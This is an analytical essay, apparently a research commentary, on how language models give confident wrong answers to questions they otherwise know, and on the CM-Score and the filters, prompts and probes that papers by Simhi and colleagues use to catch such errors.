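| 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.65 gives the lowest total, which is 1. The wrong answer at 0.9 is still above the cut-off, so one error in five counts as certain.

The rule comes from *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, where Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) used it to decide when a model should decline to answer. They set the cut-off on a separate set of questions with known answers, then had the model abstain on new questions whenever its certainty fell below the cut-off. Simhi and colleagues instead use the cut-off to define high certainty.

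This definition of certainty is relative. An error counts as certain if it scores above the level that best separates that model's right and wrong answers, and that level may be low. For the base version of Mistral-7B, Simhi and colleagues report a cut-off of 0.5 on TriviaQA with the child's school project prompt. Their examples of certain errors have first-token probabilities of 0.89 to 0.99 for instruction-tuned models but only 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49 for base models, and few people would ordinarily call 0.31 high certainty.

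Some errors will usually count as certain under the rule, because a few wrong answers nearly always score higher than some right ones. A poor measure of certainty may even produce more of these errors. If a measure were pure noise, right and wrong answers would have the same range of scores, no cut-off would separate them better than any other, and the share of errors above the chosen cut-off could be almost anything. CM cases therefore show that a measure separates right from wrong answers imperfectly, but not whether the model or the measure is at fault.

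### Why the two groups are the same size

Right answers greatly outnumber errors on questions a model knows. With the child's prompt on TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B gave 17,180 right answers and 643 HK+ errors, a ratio of about 27 to 1. If the calculation used all of these answers, the right ones would mostly determine the total, and the best cut-off would be low enough to keep nearly all the right answers above it.

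To see the effect, suppose the right answer at 0.65 in the example had a certainty of 0.35 instead. With five answers in each group, the best cut-off would be between 0.6 and 0.7. One wrong answer would be above it and one right answer below it, for a total of 2 misplaced answers.

Now suppose there are ten right answers at each of the five levels. Ten right answers would fall below the same cut-off, for a total of 11. The best cut-off drops to between 0.3 and 0.35, where the total is 3, and three of the five wrong answers now count as certain. The share of certain errors has risen from 20% to 60%, even though the wrong answers are the same.

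In early tests, Simhi and colleagues also found that using the natural ratio of right to wrong answers lowered the cut-off and increased the share of hallucinations counted as certain. This could have exaggerated the phenomenon they wanted to demonstrate, so they sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which raised the cut-off and made it harder for an error to count as certain.

The stricter cut-off also puts more right answers on the uncertain side. If 20% of Llama's right answers fell below it, a filter using this cut-off would withhold about 3,400 right answers to catch at most 643 errors. A developer seeking the best overall accuracy would choose a lower cut-off, which would let more errors through. The published shares may therefore understate how many HK+ errors would get past a practical filter.

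### How common certainty misalignment is

Between 9% and 43% of HK+ hallucinations are above the cut-off, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. This range covers six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and each figure is an average over the seven groups of realistic prompts. The table gives results for three of the models.

| | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-tuned | Gemma, instruction-tuned |
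|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability, TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| First-token probability, Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two, TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
| Gap between top two, Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.7% |
| Semantic entropy, Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% | 24.0% |

The share of errors counted as certain can depend heavily on the measure. For the base Mistral on Natural Questions, 42.1% of HK+ errors are certain by the gap, but only 20.0% are by semantic entropy. So at least half of the errors that are certain by the gap are uncertain by semantic entropy.

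These are shares of errors, not of all answers. With the child's prompt, the base Mistral gave wrong answers to about 3.5% of the questions it knew on TriviaQA and about 10.7% on Natural Questions. Multiplying these rates by the shares for first-token probability gives roughly 6 CM cases per 1,000 known questions on TriviaQA and 42 on Natural Questions.

Instruction tuning makes Mistral more certain of its wrong answers. About 20% of hallucinations have a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base model, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned model. The shares of hallucinations above the cut-off don't show this clearly, because each model has its own cut-off. On Natural Questions, the share is lower after tuning when certainty is measured by first-token probability.

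Simhi and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models are less well calibrated. Comparing only hallucinations can't establish this, because calibration also depends on the right answers, and the tuned model may have become more certain of those too. The comparison does show that a fixed cut-off of 0.5 or even 0.8 would let through many more of the tuned model's errors.

The larger Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its hallucinations as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so. This comparison covers only two sizes from one model family, so it can't establish whether certainty about hallucinations grows with scale.

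Some of the CM cases may not be errors. If the program marks a right answer wrong, that answer will usually have high certainty, as right answers do, so marking mistakes tend to fall above the cut-off. One question in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity". Gemma's answer, "species richness", was counted as a hallucination, though it is the standard ecological term for that measure. The disputed *Lost in Space* answer comes from the same list of six examples.

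Even a few marking mistakes could make up a large part of the CM group. Suppose 10 of 100 recorded errors are correct answers that were marked wrong. If 8 of those 10 and 14 of the other 90 are above the cut-off, the CM group has 22 cases, and 8 of them, more than a third, are not errors.

### Whether the same errors recur

CM cases could be noise, with different errors happening to score above the cut-off under different prompts. To test this, Simhi and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare the CM cases from every pair of the seven prompt groups. They then drew 10,000 random subsets of hallucinations of the same size and measured their overlap. The table shows the average similarity on Natural Questions.

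| | First-token probability, random subsets | First-token probability, CM cases | Semantic entropy, random subsets | Semantic entropy, CM cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 5.1% | 25.7% | 5.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral, base | 13.6% | 40.6% | 6.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma, base | 5.7% | 27.8% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 8.6% | 25.8% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 9.3% | 31.2% | 10.2% | 24.9% |
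| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 9.2% | 31.7% | 7.7% | 26.7% |

For every model and both certainty measures, the CM cases overlapped more across prompts than random subsets did. For the base Mistral, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the similarity was 40.6%, compared with 13.6% for random subsets. If the sets were equally large, about 58% of the CM cases under one prompt would also be CM cases under another, compared with 24% for random subsets.

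This shows that the model's certainty isn't random each time. But the random subsets are a weak comparison, because selecting errors by any feature of the question that stays the same across prompts would produce extra overlap. If Simhi and colleagues had selected the errors on the longest questions, those would also have recurred more often than random ones, but that wouldn't show that errors on long questions have a cause of their own.

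Some of the prompts are also very similar. One is "Could you help me with some tricky question?" and another is a reworded request for help with a question that's a bit tricky. The child's school project and the Alice-Bob story are a better pair to compare because they share little wording. For that pair, the base Mistral's CM cases had a similarity of 34.5%, compared with 12.5% for random subsets, so near-identical prompts don't explain the result.

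### Whether recurrence shows a separate mechanism

A simpler explanation is that high-certainty answers are stable because a change of prompt has to shift a lot of probability to produce a different answer. *ProSA* (2024) reports evidence for this from three chat models answering common-sense questions. The more probability a model gave its most likely next token, the less its performance on that question depended on the prompt. If so, confident errors would recur for the same reason as confident correct answers.

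An answer counts as a CM case under two prompts only if it is both wrong and certain each time. Simhi and colleagues separate these two conditions in an appendix by looking only at shared hallucinations, the questions the model got wrong under both the child's prompt and the Alice-Bob story. They also compare the CM cases with an equally large set of the least certain errors, but they don't restrict that comparison to shared hallucinations. The table shows the similarities for Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability.

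| | All errors: random | All errors: least certain | All errors: CM | Shared errors: random | Shared errors: CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 4.4% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 9.6% | 50.7% |
| Mistral, base | 12.5% | 28.9% | 34.5% | 24.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma, base | 5.7% | 23.4% | 26.5% | 13.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 7.3% | 9.5% | 18.1% | 22.4% | 34.4% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 11.1% | 16.0% | 31.5% | 22.5% | 50.1% |
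| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 7.6% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 16.4% | 54.5% |

Among the base Mistral's shared errors, the similarity between CM cases was 72.6%. Again assuming sets of equal size, about 84% of the errors that were certain under one prompt were also certain under the other, compared with 40% by chance. The overlap is therefore only partly due to the model getting the same questions wrong under both prompts, because the certainty recurs too. But the simpler explanation, in which certainty is a stable feature of how a model responds to a question, also predicts this.

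The least certain errors are a more useful comparison than random subsets, because they also recur more than random errors do. In the base Mistral, the overlap for CM cases is 22 percentage points higher than for random subsets, and the least certain errors account for 16 of those points. Most of the extra overlap in the base models therefore comes from certainty being generally stable at both ends of the scale.

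The instruction-tuned models show a clearer difference. In Mistral, the least certain errors exceed random subsets by only 5 points, while the CM cases exceed them by 20. But this difference could arise without a separate mechanism, because a low-certainty error can easily turn into a right answer under another prompt and drop out of the overlap. Comparing the most and least certain errors among shared hallucinations would remove this effect, but Simhi and colleagues compare the shared CM cases only with random subsets.

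The simpler explanation, that confident answers are hard to change, can explain why an error persists from one error-inducing prompt to the next, but not why the model made the error in the first place. In every CM case, the model answered the question correctly six times out of six under the plain prompt, then answered it wrongly with high certainty under another prompt. If confident answers are hard to change, such switches should be rare.

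All seven groups of realistic prompts use one worked example instead of three, and this change could cause the same error to recur across them with high certainty. Flawed reference answers would also create such errors.

A more direct test would compare confident errors with confident right answers at the same level of certainty, using prompts with the same number of examples. If both recurred equally often when the prompt changed, the recurrence of confident errors would need no special explanation. If the errors recurred more often, something other than certainty would have to explain the difference.

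## A score for confident errors on known answers

The CM-Score is the share of certainty misalignment (CM) cases that a mitigation method removes:

CM-Score = |M ∩ C| / |C|

C is the set of CM cases, M is the set of hallucinations the method removes, and vertical bars mean the number of cases in a set. A score of 0 means the method removed none of the CM cases, and 1 means it removed all of them.

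C has to stay fixed while the method runs. Suppose a method lowers the probability of "hydrogen gas" from 0.98 to 0.40, but the model still prints it. With C fixed, this case counts as a failure. If researchers rebuilt C afterwards using new certainty measurements, the case would drop out, and the score could rise even though the model still gave the false answer.

### What counts as removing an error

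*HACK* defines M only as the set of "successfully mitigated hallucinations". Its appendix explains how two of the methods estimate certainty but not what counts as success, so we have to infer that from what each method does. Certainty-based filters and probes (classifiers that check the model's activations for signs of a hallucination) withhold answers, so success for these methods means abstention. A prompt can lead the model either to abstain or to answer correctly, and both seem to count as success.

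The score therefore gives a withheld answer the same credit as a correct one. Two methods could both score 0.5, one by correcting half of the CM cases and the other by withholding answers to half of them. The difference matters because the model has shown that it can answer these questions. Reporting corrected and withheld answers separately would show the difference.

The steering experiment in the same paper uses a narrower test of success that counts only right answers. Its correction rates for hallucinations despite knowledge (HK+) therefore can't be compared with CM-Scores.

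A prompt can also lead the model to replace one wrong answer with another. If the model changes "hydrogen gas" to "chlorine", the new answer is still a hallucination by the paper's definition, so the change shouldn't count as removing one. Simhi and colleagues don't say how they treat such cases, or whether "I am not sure, but hydrogen gas" would count as a removal.

### The earlier CHOKE-Score

The CHOKE-Score is the same fraction under its earlier name, with CHOKE cases as the set C. It first appeared in the August 2025 revision of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. In the February version, Simhi and colleagues instead reported the percentage of all HK+ hallucinations, confident or not, that each method failed to remove, so lower was better. A method that left 30 errors out of 100 would get 30% whether the model was certain of all 30 or none of them, so these percentages can't be converted into CHOKE-Scores.

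The February version does have an explicit rule, which removes errors whose certainty falls below the threshold. One sentence has "uncertainty" where it should have "certainty", but the results make the meaning clear. One of the filters used first-token probability, which was also one of the three measures that defined CHOKE. With the same cut-off, the errors this filter missed were exactly the CHOKE cases according to that measure, so its failure on them followed from the definition and was not a finding about the model.

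The CM-Score can have the same problem. When certainty is measured by first-token probability, an error counts as certain only if it is above a cut-off. A filter that withholds every answer below that cut-off therefore withholds none of the certain errors and must score 0. Raising the filter's cut-off would improve the score, but the filter would also withhold more right answers.

*HACK* avoids an exact overlap because its two certainty-based filters estimate certainty in other ways. One counts the different answers among the samples, and the other averages the samples' log-probabilities. Both are still close to semantic entropy because they also rely on repeated samples. An error with low semantic entropy will usually be rated as certain by these filters too, so we should expect them to do worse on CM cases than on other errors, and the size of that drop is more informative than the fact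 that it occurs.

### Strict and flexible versions

Simhi and colleagues can calculate a separate score for each certainty measure, but they report two that combine all three:

strict score (CM) = |M ∩ C_all| / |C_all|

flexible score (CM-F) = |M ∩ C_any| / |C_any|

The strict version of the score uses C_all, the errors that all three measures flag as certain, and the flexible version uses C_any, the errors that at least one measure flags. "Strict" refers only to the rule for including an error, so a method can score higher on the strict version than on the flexible one.

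The strict version protects against the faults of any one measure. For instance, when right and wrong answers share a first token, both token measures may flag an error that semantic entropy does not. This can keep the error out of the strict set, but it would still enter the flexible one. Since the two token measures often agree, the strict set depends mainly on whether semantic entropy agrees with them.

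Suppose a model makes 100 HK+ hallucinations. First-token probability flags 20 of them, the gap flags 22 and semantic entropy flags 15. All three measures flag 8 of the errors, and 34 are flagged by at least one. A mitigation method removes 70 of the 100 errors, including 17 of the 34 and 3 of the 8.

| Errors | Number | Removed | Share removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All HK+ hallucinations | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
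| Flagged by no measure | 66 | 53 | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Flagged by at least one (flexible) | 34 | 17 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| Flagged by all three (strict) | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.14 to 0.69 |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. With only 8 cases, the strict score could plausibly be anywhere from poor to about as good as the overall figure. A method that removed 70 of the 100 errors at random would remove three or fewer of the 8 about 5% of the time, but 17 or fewer of the 34 only about 0.2% of the time. In this example, the flexible score is therefore much better evidence that the method removes confident errors less often than other errors, although it uses a looser definition of them.

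Simhi and colleagues give the share of errors that each measure flags, but not the sizes of the strict and flexible sets. The shares still limit those sizes, because the strict set can't be larger than the smallest of the three flagged groups and the flexible set can't be smaller than the largest. For the base version of Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the strict set is at most 20.0% of HK+ errors, and the flexible set is at least 42.1% and could be nearly all of them. On TriviaQA, the strict set is at most 11.2%, and the flexible set is between 18.1% and 46.9%.

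Some strict sets probably also contain few cases. Methods that need training use half of the data for it and are tested on the other half. Llama made 643 HK+ errors on TriviaQA with the child's prompt, so about 320 would be left for testing. If all three measures flagged 8% of those, as in the example, the strict set would have about 26 cases. A score of 0.5 on 26 cases has an interval of about 0.18 on either side.

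### A method that withholds everything

A method that withholds every answer has a CM-Score of 1 because it removes every confident error. It also removes every right answer, but this doesn't lower the score because the formula doesn't include right answers.

Simhi and colleagues therefore report three companion figures, which they call accuracy on hallucinations (H-ACC), accuracy on non-hallucinations (NH-ACC) and overall accuracy (ACC). They print no formulas for these, but for a method that only withholds answers, the figures amount to

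H-ACC = errors removed / all HK+ hallucinations

NH-ACC = right answers kept / all right answers

ACC = (errors removed + right answers kept) / all answers

"Accuracy" here describes the method's decisions to keep or withhold answers. It isn't the share of questions the model answers correctly.

The next table compares the method from the worked example with three useless methods. It assumes that the example method withholds 10% of right answers. The last two columns give overall accuracy on a test with equal numbers of right answers and errors, and on one with 27 right answers per error, the ratio for Llama with the child's prompt.

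| Method | Strict CM-Score | H-ACC | NH-ACC | ACC, equal numbers | ACC, 27 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Withholds nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Withholds 70% at random | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Worked example | 0.375 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Withholding answers at random is useless, but on average it gets a higher CM-Score than the example method. It also does as well on confident errors as on errors in general, so a small gap between the CM-Score and H-ACC is a sign of quality only if the method also keeps most of the right answers.

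Overall accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of right and wrong answers. With equal numbers of each, the example method clearly beats the others, but at the natural ratio, withholding nothing does best. Errors are then so rare that leaving them all in lowers accuracy less than losing a tenth of the right answers. Simhi and colleagues use equal numbers to set the certainty threshold, but they don't state the mix used for the overall accuracy figures.

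For a fairer comparison, researchers could adjust each filter or probe until it withheld the same share of right answers, say 5%, and then compare CM-Scores. Better still, they could repeat this at several levels and plot the score against the share of right answers withheld. Prompts are harder to compare this way because they have no cut-off to adjust.

NH-ACC averages over right answers at every level of certainty. A method that catches confident errors has to tell them apart from confident right answers. If it mistakes a confident right answer for an error, it withholds an answer that a user could most safely have relied on. The share of confident right answers that a method keeps would measure this problem directly.

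### Confident errors outside the score

The score covers only questions that pass the knowledge test, so it leaves out uninformed guesses, which are confident errors on questions the model never answered correctly.

Simhi and colleagues exclude these guesses because ignorance or a learned falsehood could explain them, and they want to study answers that conflict with the model's own knowledge. They compare this with the distinction in *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) between false answers and answers that don't match a model's "beliefs", and they call their own cases "dishonest" hallucinations. That word is too strong for the evidence, since six right answers to one prompt don't establish what the model believed when it answered another.

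For someone who relies on the answers, the omission could be large. For the base Mistral on Natural Questions, multiplying the share of questions it knows, its error rate on them and the share of those errors that first-token probability flags gives CM cases on about 1.1% of all questions. The questions it never answers correctly make up 64.2%. If only 2% of its wrong answers to those questions were above the same cut-off, they would outnumber the CM cases. The same is true on TriviaQA. (These are rough figures, because the error rates and the certainty results come from slightly different sets of prompts and marking rules.)

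The companion figures would also leave out these confident guesses if they cover only the same known questions. The formula would work just as well on the excluded errors. Researchers could define C as the confident errors on questions the model never answered correctly, and report that score beside the CM-Score to show whether a method removes confident errors in general or only those on known questions.

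### What a report of the score should disclose

Two studies can use the same formula and still measure different things, because nearly every choice made before applying it changes which errors are in C. A reader needs at least the following details to compare the studies.

| Detail to disclose | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model version and set of questions | Each model has its own C, and some errors are easier to remove than others |
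| Knowledge test, including prompts, samples and pass mark | A looser test lets in questions the model only half knows |
| Prompts used to cause errors, including worked examples | Different prompts produce different errors |
| Marking rules and filters | Right answers marked wrong tend to be confident, so they collect in C |
| Certainty measures, temperature and number of samples | These decide which errors look certain |
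| Certainty threshold and the mix of answers used to set it | A lower threshold adds less certain errors |
| Meaning of "removed", with corrected and withheld answers separate | A blank and a right answer otherwise get the same credit |
| Share of right answers kept | Withholding everything gives a perfect score |
| Number of cases in C, with intervals | A score from 8 cases could be far from the true rate |
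| Method of averaging, and the models in each average | The same counts can give different averages |

Two scores can be incompatible just because they use different knowledge tests. The test in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* requires at least 0.2 of the probability to be on the right answer, so a wrong first token can have at most 0.8. An error like "hydrogen gas", at 0.98, would be excluded if its first token were also wrong for the question, even though the CM-Score is meant to capture such errors. A CM-Score based on this test would therefore cover errors made with less certainty.

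An average score across models can weight each model equally or each case equally, and the results can differ. Suppose a method removes 3 of 8 CM cases for one model and 40 of 50 for another. Averaging the two models' scores gives 0.59, but pooling the cases gives 43 of 58, or 0.74. Simhi and colleagues average their main results over six models and all prompts, but they test the prompt-based methods only on the three instruction-tuned models. The prompt-based methods are therefore tested on a different set of errors from the filters and probes they are compared with.

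Pooling prompts adds less evidence than the number of cases suggests, because the same questions often produce CM cases under several prompts. Seventy cases from seven prompts may come from far fewer than 70 questions, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the interval from resampled questions, each with its results from all the prompts.

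## What the score shows about mitigation methods

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compare two filters, two prompts and two probes, one of which they designed. The prompts remove the smallest share of certainty misalignment (CM) cases, the filters remove somewhat more, and the probes remove the most. This ranking needs careful interpretation because the six methods use different information and only the probes learn from labelled examples of errors.

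### Comparing repeated samples

Both filters have the model answer the same question several times, and withhold its answer if the samples suggest too much doubt. The sampling filter counts the different answers:

certainty = 1 − (number of different answers / number of samples)

This score rises as the samples agree more, so it measures certainty, although *HACK* calls it an uncertainty score. With ten samples, it ranges from 0, when every answer is different, to 0.9, when all ten are the same.

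The other filter uses predictive entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain:

PE ≈ −(1/L) × sum over samples of ln p(answer)

Here L is the number of samples and p(answer) is the probability the model gives to each sampled answer. Unlike semantic entropy, predictive entropy doesn't group answers that mean the same thing.

The table shows both measures for four invented sets of samples for the hydrochloric acid question. The calculations assume that the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears, and that answers with any difference in wording count as different answers.

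| Ten samples | Sampling certainty | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hydrogen gas" ten times | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Hydrogen gas" nine times, "chlorine" once | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Hydrogen gas" five times, "hydrogen chloride" five times | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Hydrogen gas" eight times, "H2 gas" once, "gaseous hydrogen" once | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0 |

The sampling filter rates a nine-to-one split the same as an even one, because it ignores how often each answer appears. Both filters also wrongly count varied wording as uncertainty. In the last row, the model is certain that the gas is hydrogen, but that row has the lowest certainty of the four by the sampling measure and nearly the highest predictive entropy.

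### Asking the model to check itself

The self-reflection prompt comes from Feng and colleagues, whose rule for setting a cut-off also defines high certainty in *HACK*. After the model has answered, the method prompts it to label the answer true or false, and withholds the answer if the label is false. The label comes from the same model as the answer, so a model that strongly favours "hydrogen gas" may well label it true.

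Null-shot prompting, which Taveekitworachai and colleagues introduced in 2024, tells the model to use examples from a section of the prompt that doesn't exist. The hope is that the model, which tends to make things up, will act as if it had seen useful examples and give better answers. The instruction doesn't invite the model to abstain, so when the method works, it should mostly be by correcting answers, whereas self-reflection works by withholding them. The CM-Score counts both corrected and withheld answers as removals.

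### Reading the model's activations

For their probes, Simhi and colleagues use activations from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to, at the last token and the 15th layer. They fit a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ))

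The h values are the activations, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. Training sets the weights and the constant so that known hallucinations get high probabilities and known right answers get low ones. The method then withholds any answer whose probability is above a cut-off, normally 0.5. Unlike steering, the method doesn't change the activations.

The 15th layer is about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers each, but about a third of the way through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. The best layer may differ between models, so probes fitted to each model's best layer could do better than the published ones.

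A probe would be of little use if it worked only on the prompt that produced its training examples. In a separate experiment, Simhi and colleagues trained probes to tell hallucinations despite knowledge (HK+) from right answers under some types of prompt, then tested them on another type. Their accuracy was usually within 5% of that of a probe trained on the tested type. Simhi and colleagues take this as a sign that a similar mechanism underlies the errors, whatever prompt induces them.

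Part of that success may come from a probe recognising questions from its training data that the model got wrong. All the prompt types draw on the same pool of known questions, and around half of the errors under one type also occur under another. The probe could therefore have met the test questions in training, unless the researchers put all of each question's answers in either the training set or the test set.

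Simhi and colleagues found that a probe trained on a generic set of examples was worse at detecting a model's hallucinations than one trained on examples built for that model.

### Training a probe on more confident errors

Confident errors are a minority of HK+ errors, so the training data for an ordinary probe contains few of them. Simhi and colleagues built a variant, the CM-tuned probe, by repeating CM cases until these made up 65% of the training data. They expected this to raise the CM-Score with little effect on overall accuracy.

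Suppose the training data contains 500 right answers and 500 errors, and 100 of the errors are CM cases. To make CM cases 65% of the data while keeping everything else, the 100 cases must appear about 17 times each, for a total of about 1,670 examples. CM cases then have far more influence on the probe, but it still has only 100 different ones to learn from.

The repetition also raises the share of errors in the training data, in this example from 50% to 81%, so the probe rates every answer as more likely to be wrong. If CM cases had exactly the same kinds of activations as other errors, the tuned probe would act like the ordinary one with its cut-off lowered from 0.5 to about 0.19. It would catch more confident errors only because it withheld more answers of every kind, including right ones.

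Stable overall accuracy wouldn't rule this out. On a test with equal numbers of errors and right answers, a probe that caught 3% more of the errors and lost 3% more of the right answers would have the same overall accuracy as before. To show that the tuning helps the probe detect confident errors, researchers would have to lower the ordinary probe's cut-off until both probes kept the same share of right answers, and then compare their CM-Scores.

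Mistakes in marking answers could harm the tuned probe more than the ordinary one. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 recorded errors were actually right answers, and 8 of those 10 were among the 22 CM cases. With 100 right answers added, 5% of the training data would be mislabeled. Raising the CM cases to 65% would increase that to about 24%, and nearly all of the wrong labels would teach the probe to withhold confident right answers.

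### How the methods compare

Simhi and colleagues average the results on Natural Questions over all the prompts and the six models. For self-reflection and null-shot prompting, they include only the three instruction-tuned models. They plot the individual scores in charts and describe the differences in the text as follows.

| Method | CM-Score | Compared with the standard figures |
|---|---|---|
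| Self-reflection and null-shot prompts | Lowest | Good on some of them, with the largest drop on CM cases |
| Sampling and predictive entropy filters | Second lowest | High overall and on hallucinations in general, much lower on CM cases |
| Ordinary probe | Second highest | Stable, with only a minor drop on CM cases |
| CM-tuned probe | Highest | Also fairly stable |

The standard figures here are overall accuracy, the share of all HK+ hallucinations removed, and the share of correct answers kept. On TriviaQA, the filters' strict and flexible CM-Scores are again both below the accuracy figures.

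The tuned probe beats existing methods by 1% to 5%, a gain Simhi and colleagues call "slight". The range is presumably its lead over the ordinary probe, the next-best method, since they describe the prompts and filters as doing much worse on CM cases than elsewhere.

The published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, which uses the older name CHOKE, also finds that existing methods do worse on these cases than on hallucinations in general, and that the researchers' own probe does best.

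The paper's first version tested three filters and no other mitigation methods. The filters were based on sampling, predictive entropy and the probability of the first token. Simhi and colleagues used the child's school project prompt on TriviaQA and the Alice-Bob story on Natural Questions, and measured the share of all HK+ hallucinations that each filter left in place. The sampling filter consistently left more than the other two, which still left a notable share. This may be partly because the sampling filter doesn't distinguish a model that gives the same answer nearly every time from one whose answers are evenly split.

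A first-token filter that uses the cut-off for high certainty misses every CM case by definition. The share of all HK+ errors it would remove is therefore 100% minus the share of high-certainty errors in *HACK*.

| | All HK+ errors removed, TriviaQA | All HK+ errors removed, Natural Questions | CM cases removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 82.4% | 60.4% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 77.6% | 71.3% | 0% |
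| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 71.3% | 0% |

In the last column, the CM cases are those that first-token probability flags. A developer who looked only at the first two columns would think the filter worked well.

### Whether certainty filters fail by construction

The main objection to the comparison is that methods that withhold uncertain answers are nearly guaranteed to do badly on errors chosen for their certainty, as the zeros in the last column illustrate. In the first version of their earlier paper, Simhi and colleagues acknowledged that such methods should be expected to struggle, but argued that the methods consistently miss a distinct type of error, whichever measure and cut-off are used.

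The filters in *HACK* don't use the three measures that define CM cases, so a filter could in principle detect an error that all three measures classify as certain.

However, the differences between the calculations may not be useful. Even when the samples agree in meaning, as they do for errors in the strict set, the sampling filter is more likely to withhold the answer if their wording varies, as with "H2 gas" and "gaseous hydrogen". Some of the filters' successes on strict cases may therefore come from the model's choice of words, which has nothing to do with whether the answer is true.

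There is also evidence that the two families of measure carry much the same information. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, compared a measure based on the first token with one based on agreement in meaning among repeated samples. They used three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Their first-token confidence is

confidence = 1 − (entropy of the K most likely first tokens / highest possible entropy)

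If K is 10 and the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the confidence is about 0.70. If one token has a probability of 0.98 and another has 0.02, the confidence is about 0.96. Gabriel and Wang found that this measure detected hallucinations as well as, or slightly better than, agreement among samples, although it needs only one answer from the model.

Two measures can be equally good at detecting errors and still miss different ones, so this result doesn't prove that they overlap. Token measures and semantic entropy did disagree about many of the base Mistral model's errors. The first reply is therefore somewhat persuasive for the flexible score, but less so for the strict one, which requires low semantic entropy.

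### How large a gap to expect

Another reply is that the definitions determine only the direction of the drop, and its size must be measured experimentally. A filter that removes 70% of all errors might remove 60% of CM cases or 10%, and a developer would want to know which.

This is a good reason to report the score. But a large gap doesn't show that CM cases are a special kind of error, because selection alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a filter removes the 70% of HK+ errors with the lowest certainty by its own measure, and CM cases are the 20% of errors with the highest certainty by a second measure. The table shows the CM-Score to expect if both measures follow bell curves and CM cases differ in no other way.

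| Correlation between the two measures | Expected CM-Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 |

A moderate correlation of 0.5 is enough to lower the score from 0.70 to 0.42. If researchers measured the correlation among HK+ errors, they could calculate the expected score for each filter and see whether the actual score was lower. Only the difference would need further explanation. Without this comparison, the filters' results can help someone decide whether to rely on a filter, but they do little to support the claim in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that these errors are "fundamentally distinct from other hallucinations".

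The comparison also doesn't test whether the model's knowledge makes confident errors harder to remove. Simhi and colleagues compare CM cases with HK+ hallucinations in general, and the model passed the knowledge test on both, so the two groups differ only in certainty. To test the effect of knowledge, they would have to run the same methods on equally certain uninformed guesses. If the filters missed just as many of those, the knowledge test would not help predict which errors a filter misses.

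### Whether the prompts answer the objection

The two prompts show the largest drop of all, even though neither compares a certainty score with a cut-off. This seems to be the best evidence that something about CM cases also makes them hard for methods that don't use such a cut-off.

The likely reason is that a confident answer is harder to change. Suppose a prompt triples the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. If the model originally gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.45 and the right one 0.40, the right answer is now more likely. If the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.02, the wrong answer still has about 94% of their combined probability, and the prompt would have to increase the right answer's relative probability 49 times to make the two equally likely. Any method that shifts the model slightly towards another answer will therefore fix uncertain errors first.

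Self-reflection can fail for a related reason. A model that strongly favours an answer when writing it will often favour the same answer when asked to check it, so the check partly measures the model's certainty again.

The prompts' results therefore show that the difficulty extends beyond filters with a cut-off, but not that CM cases have a separate cause, since an ordinary link between certainty and stability predicts the same drop. This reply is stronger than the first one but doesn't fully answer the objection.

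The result also depends on which prompts the researchers chose. By definition, the model answered every CM question correctly six times out of six under the plain prompt with three worked examples. Asking each question again with that prompt would beat every method in the comparison. It would correct all the CM cases, for a CM-Score of 1, and keep all the right answers, because the test contains only questions that the model answers correctly under that prompt.

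That perfect score would be as circular as the first-token filter's zero, because the researchers used the plain prompt to choose the questions. On other questions, the plain prompt would give wrong answers too. The comparison supports the claim that self-reflection and null-shot prompts did worst, but it doesn't establish that prompting in general is a poor remedy for confident errors.

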